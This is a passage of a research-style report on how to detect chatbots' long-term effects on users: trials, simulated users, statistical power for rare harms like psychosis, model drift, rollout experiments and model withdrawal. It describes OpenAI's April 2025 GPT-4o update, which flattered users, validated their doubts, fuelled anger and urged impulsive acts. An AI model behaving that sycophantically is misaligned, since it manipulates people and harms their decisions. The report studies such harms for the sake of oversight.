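A study of colonoscopies used a more objective outcome, how often doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Some doctors now have AI to point them out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the study, published in 2025 by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent of unaided procedures afterwards. Critics pointed out that the patients in the two periods differed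 in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill should probably have reduced that number too.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a better-designed experiment with medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China. The researchers decided separately whether each novice had AI help while training and while diagnosing. Among novices who diagnosed without help, any difference between those who had trained with AI and those who had not must come from what they learned. A school could run the same experiment with a chatbot and an essay-planning test. To study the loss of a skill, it would have to start with pupils who could already plan an essay and maintain the difference in chatbot access for much longer.

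### Simulated users

If trials with real people would take too long, a developer can simulate the people. The developer gives a language model a description of a person and a situation, and the model writes that person's messages while the chatbot being tested replies.

These simulated conversations become less realistic the longer they run. The simulator has only the description and the text so far to work from, while a real user is also affected by what happens between sessions, such as sleep, a new job or an argument with her sister. Mitchell and colleagues note that it is hard for simulators to keep a personality steady while letting the person's life change, and that the number of directions a life could take grows with every session. Models are also poor at judging elapsed time, so a simulator may treat ten weekly sessions as one long chat.

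Errors also build on each other, because each message responds to the last. If each of the simulator's messages has a 1 percent chance of starting a lasting departure from realistic behaviour, 82 percent of conversations will still be realistic after 20 of those messages, but only 5 percent after 300. Once the simulator departs from realistic behaviour, the chatbot under test responds to that behaviour, and its replies make the conversation even less realistic.

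A model told to play a 70-year-old widow may also produce a stereotype, so a test with 1,000 simulated widows may contain much less variety than a test with 30 real ones.

Testers could check simulated users against a completed trial by running them through four weeks with Kirk's five versions and seeing whether the advantage in engagingness shrinks from 11 points to 4. If it did, they would have some reason to trust the simulator for a month of similar conversations, though not for a year. They would need an unpublished trial, because the simulator's training data may include accounts of a published one.

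### What 2,000 people cannot show

Trials with a few thousand people can detect small changes in an average, but they are almost useless for rare outcomes. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have an expected 0.7 such people per group in that week. If the chatbot doubled the rate, the expected number in its group would be 1.4, and there would still be a 25 percent chance of seeing no cases there.

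The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual significance level, is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Effect of the chatbot on a 0.07% rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Raises it 14-fold, to about 1% | 1,000 |
| Doubles it, to 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Raises it by a tenth, to 0.077% | 2.4 million |

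A trial of 2,000 people would therefore detect only a very large increase in the rate. Yet if a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users raised the rate by a tenth, 84,000 more people would be affected in a week. A longer trial would collect more cases, but many would come from the same people. If researchers excluded people with a history of psychosis to protect them, they would find even fewer cases.

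Measuring a milder symptom in everyone does not solve the problem. If one person in 1,000 became severely delusional and moved three standard deviations on a questionnaire, the group's average would move by 0.003 standard deviations, far less than any of these trials could detect. The paper on the individual surrogate paradox makes the related point that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criterion, which concerns whole populations, and still be misleading about particular people. A chatbot that comforts most users and endangers a few could have good average scores on every measure.

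Researchers would need fewer participants if they recruited people at higher risk, with their consent and under close supervision. If 5 percent of them would normally relapse during the trial, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But it may be unethical to give such people a chatbot that researchers suspect of harming them. Researchers could ethically test whether a safer version reduces relapses among people who already use chatbots.

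### Whether results apply to the next model

The model tested in a trial is usually out of date by the time researchers publish the results. GPT-4o, which Fang and colleagues tested, is now out of date, and Kirk and colleagues used an open model far smaller than the leading ones. Applying such results to a new chatbot relies on the surrogate index's comparability assumption.

We have a little evidence on how far results carry over from one model to another. To interpret their main trial, Velez and colleagues needed to know that their two models could persuade people at all, so they tested both in single open conversations. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. Both effects were large and in the same direction. Claude's was almost 50% larger, though that difference could be due to chance. A developer could reasonably expect an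 effect to keep its direction when the model changes, but should be much less confident about its size.

Results should carry over better to later models when a trial varies one property of a model instead of comparing whole products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on the same scale as their own five versions. The median 2025 model scored 0.28. In their trial, engagement and attachment peaked at about 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people seem to have found the warmth excessive. A developer could score its next model the same way and use the trial's results to estimate the effect. If the score had risen from 0.28 to 0.5, the developer would have reason to expect more attachment without running a new trial.

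This shortcut has weaknesses. A language model did the scoring, based on replies to 100 test prompts. Two models with the same score may differ in other ways that matter, such as how well they remember a user's life or how good their advice is. Users might not tire of a much more capable companion within four weeks, in which case the fall from 11 points to 4 would no longer be a guide.

Developers could check the score's predictions with a small trial at each release. They could randomly give volunteers either the old model or the new one for four weeks, then compare the change in attachment with the predicted change. That would test whether the property still has the same short-run effect. To learn what that effect means for people's lives, somebody would still have to follow the same users for years. A company could randomly assign volunteers to a model with a warm or plain manner, keep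 that manner through every change of model, and measure the volunteers' attachment after four weeks and their friendships after two years.

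## Whether harm can be detected and undone after release

Most long-run effects will appear after release, whatever tests and trials a developer runs beforehand. Someone then has to notice the harm, establish that a chatbot caused it, and be able to stop it. OpenAI did all of this within days in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, but that fault was unusually easy to see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

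The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

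The automated tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the chatbot. These users seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the test results were good.

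The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched users' feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

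OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to its hands-on testers. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. For some releases, it planned to have volunteers try the model first. It had said little about this update because it expected few people to notice, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

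### What the episode shows about staged release

The episode is good evidence that wide use can reveal a fault that tests have missed, and that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. It is weaker evidence for starting small, because OpenAI ran a small A/B test first and the result was favourable. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like being agreed with. Adding more users would only have made that measurement more precise. To catch the fault at that stage, OpenAI would have had to decide beforehand to measure something else, such as how often the model endorsed users' mistakes.

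The fault was also visible in single replies, and it appeared overnight, so users could compare the model with the one they had talked to earlier that week. If OpenAI had made GPT-4o slightly more agreeable every month for a year, users would have had no sudden change to notice.

Restoring the old version did not undo what people had done in the meantime. It would not, for example, have given a job back to someone who had resigned that weekend. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many users acted on the model's encouragement.

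### Tracing a slow effect to a chatbot

Suppose surveys in 2030 find that 20-year-olds have fewer close friends than 20-year-olds used to. If researchers suspect chatbots are the cause, they will have few non-users to study, and most users will have used several models. A student might write essays with ChatGPT, search with Gemini and talk to a companion app, so researchers could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

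Even a record of which model a user selected can be wrong about which model replied. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that ChatGPT's head confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Researchers studying attachment to a particular model would be most interested in those conversations.

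Effects also spread to people who do not use chatbots. If a student starts confiding in a chatbot instead of his roommate, the roommate loses a confidant too. Suppose chatbot use reduces the time users spend with friends by three hours a week, and reduces it by one hour for the non-users around them. A comparison of the two groups would show a difference of two hours, which would understate the effect on users by a third and miss the effect on non-users.

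### Models that change after release

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model, by Wu's count. OpenAI changed it repeatedly, so two people who used "GPT-4o" a year apart used noticeably different models. Software developers can still get a fixed copy of the November 2024 version, but by August 2026 OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of the later version. If researchers find that people who relied on GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 fared badly, they may be unable to test the model those people used.

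Companies do not always announce such changes. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far the day's answer, **u**, was from the model's average answer to the same question, **v**:

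distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their meanings diverge. A lasting jump in the distance suggests that somebody has changed the model.

The researchers found jumps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The jumps appeared even in models without internet access, whose answers could not have changed in response to the news. Only the 2 October jump had a known cause, an update to GPT-4o. The changes in wording were mild. On 24 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how people with different incomes would vote. The next day it still declined, but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

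The jump on 3 September affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two competitors are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so the cause may have been in the researchers' own setup, but Cen and colleagues could not identify it. They also questioned the models through programming interfaces instead of the chatbots most people use, and the chatbots may change more often. The study cost only about $33,000, not counting free credits from two of the companies, so outsiders can afford to monitor models this way. If companies published a dated list of every change, outsiders could match the jumps to their causes.

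### Releasing a feature in random order

A developer can make effects easier to trace by giving a new feature to a random half of its users now and to the rest in a year. Facebook ran a similar two-year experiment with quality controls, in which the early effect on activity later reversed.

If users influence each other, the developer can randomise whole regions instead of individual users. The number of regions then matters far more than the number of users. Suppose the developer randomises 50 regions with a million users each, and the correlation between users in the same region is only 0.01. The correction for grouped test prompts divides the 50 million users by 1 + 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000. The sample is then equivalent to roughly 5,000 independent users, enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations.

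Companies already release features region by region. In January 2026 OpenAI said it had introduced in "most markets" a system that predicts whether a user is under 18. If it had chosen the order of countries at random, researchers could have compared teenagers in the early countries with those in the late ones. When a company chooses the order for legal or commercial reasons, the early countries may differ from the late ones even before the release.

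Researchers have used field experiments to study AI at work. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites one at two companies in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, completed about 26 percent more tasks. That experiment measured output while developers had the tool. No chatbot company appears to have published a rollout experiment that followed users' skills or friendships for years.

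### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Governments sometimes create a comparison group by accident. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. Researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in countries where nothing had changed:

effect = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before)

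If Italians went from 10 contributions a week to 9, while the French went from 10 to 10.2, the estimated effect would be −1.2 contributions a week. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

Three analyses of public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, each reached a different answer. Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) before the ban ended, then replaced it a year later with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi and colleagues studied a much longer period.

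| Analysis | Period | Apparent effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | First two working days of the ban | Programmers affiliated with an organisation were about 50% less likely to release software, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days; experienced ones showed no overall change |
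| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after | Productivity fell by 6.4% and use of new programming languages by 8.4% |

The analyses disagree partly because they measured different things. Software releases are rare, so the 50 percent fall means that the share of programmers releasing software on a given day dropped from about 2.4 to 1.2 percent. The same paper found no significant change in its other measures of output. Italians could also get around the ban, and Copilot still worked. Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds made little difference to their results. Their productivity estimate is the most useful of the three because it covers a longer period.

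Their finding about skills is less convincing. They counted a programmer as acquiring a skill when he used a new programming language, but with ChatGPT he could publish code in a language he barely understood. The fall in this measure during the ban may show that people stopped trying unfamiliar languages without help, and it is weak evidence of what they had learned.

ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so the ban can show what programmers lost in a month without it, but not how years of use affect their unaided ability. A similar ban today would reveal more about dependence if researchers tested people's skills as well as counting their output.

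### Learning from people's conversations

Researchers can also study conversations directly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that records of these conversations show ordinary behaviour better than a trial in which people chat on a schedule, and that more users can now donate anonymised chats. The shared conversations in WildChat were good enough for rough forecasts of new models' behaviour. But donors choose to take part, and someone who is ashamed of talking to a chatbot every night is unlikely to donate the transcripts.

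Companies have far more complete records and can publish totals without publishing conversations, as OpenAI did when it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Mitchell and colleagues recommend stronger privacy protection, including local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before anyone collects it.

In a simple version, a program on each user's device checks for signs of attachment and then tosses a coin. On heads, it reports the true answer. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. No single report reveals much about its user, but the company can still estimate the true share. If a share *y* of all reports are "yes", the share of attached users is:

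2(*y* − 0.25)

The noise makes rare signs hard to measure. With a million users, the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, larger than the 0.15 percent that OpenAI estimated. With 100 million users, it shrinks to 0.017 points. A company with ChatGPT's audience could therefore protect its users this way and still get a usable figure, but a small company could not.

Conversation records alone cannot show what caused a change. If signs of attachment doubled in a year, the chatbot might have made people more attached, or more people who were already lonely might have started using it. The records would be much more informative if the company had given users the model in random order and also asked some of them about their lives outside the chat.

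### Who reports on social impacts

Outsiders do much of the work of examining models after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports developers published when releasing a model and 183 evaluations published later, mostly by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven social impacts, from 0 for no detail to 3 for enough to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. The table shows the average scores for OpenAI's models.

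| Social impact | OpenAI's own release reports | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 2.8 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 2.8 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 0.24 | None found |

The scoring method probably explains part of the gap. A release report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, while outside papers seem to count only towards the subjects they cover. The scores also measure detail, so a thorough account of a bad test could get a 3. But the last two rows show a real limit on what outsiders can do, because only the company knows what it spent and whom it paid to read violent text.

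Developers' reporting has become less detailed in some areas. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for Llama 2 and only vaguely for Llama 4. The trend for bias is less steady, with the average falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then recovering to 1.09.

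Interviews with developers suggest that incentives matter as much as technical difficulty. One developer said that companies play down bias because of the political climate, and another said that they keep quiet about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Another explanation was that companies run evaluations when doing so helps sell the product or when regulators require it.

The review left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. It therefore does not show how well anyone reports long-run effects. If companies have become less open about their electricity use, which they can measure, they probably won't volunteer evidence that their users are losing skills.

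### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days, before users had much time to get used to it. Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder, and the company restored it within days because users protested in August 2025.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from those protests. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports complaints from other users that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

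The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what attachment can be like but not how common it is. They also show that waiting for evidence of attachment is risky, because the people who felt most attached had the strongest reasons to object when OpenAI tried to reduce the harm. Wu notes that the company had presented GPT-5's lower rate of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement on GPT-4o.

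OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. By then OpenAI had used the earlier complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI therefore kept some of what people had liked about GPT-4o, and if warmth was part of what made users dependent, withdrawing the model removed only part of the cause.

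A company could learn much more from removing a model if it removed it for randomly chosen users first. In GPT-4o's last weeks, 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people. OpenAI could have asked them for volunteers and moved a random half to the new model three months before the others. With 6,400 people in each group, it could have detected a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness or time spent with friends. That would have shown whether losing the model hurt people, and whether they turned to friends or to another chatbot.

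### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. It can release a corrected version, but everyone who downloaded the old one has to choose to replace it, and the developer may not know who they are.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. They found that this use is already widespread but often hard to track. They compared the models to equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone networks kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing the models later could also take years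 and cost taxpayers billions.

Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. These include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Alibaba cannot switch the assistant off, which gives Airbnb some protection. But if Alibaba discovered a dangerous fault in Qwen, it would have no contract under which to warn Airbnb and no way to repair Airbnb's copies itself.

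The comparison with Huawei probably overstates how hard it would be for a single company to remove a model. Replacing a model means changing software and testing it again, which is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts. The comparison fits the economy as a whole better, because nobody has a list of the companies that would need to act. The committees are mainly worried about China, but a faulty American model with published weights would be just as hard to recall.

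Published weights make later testing easier because they stay the same unless somebody changes them. Researchers can test in 2030 exactly the model people used in 2026, which they may never be able to do with the later GPT-4o. A business that uses a model with published weights can prepare for a fault by recording which version each product runs, subscribing to the developer's security notices, and keeping a tested replacement ready.
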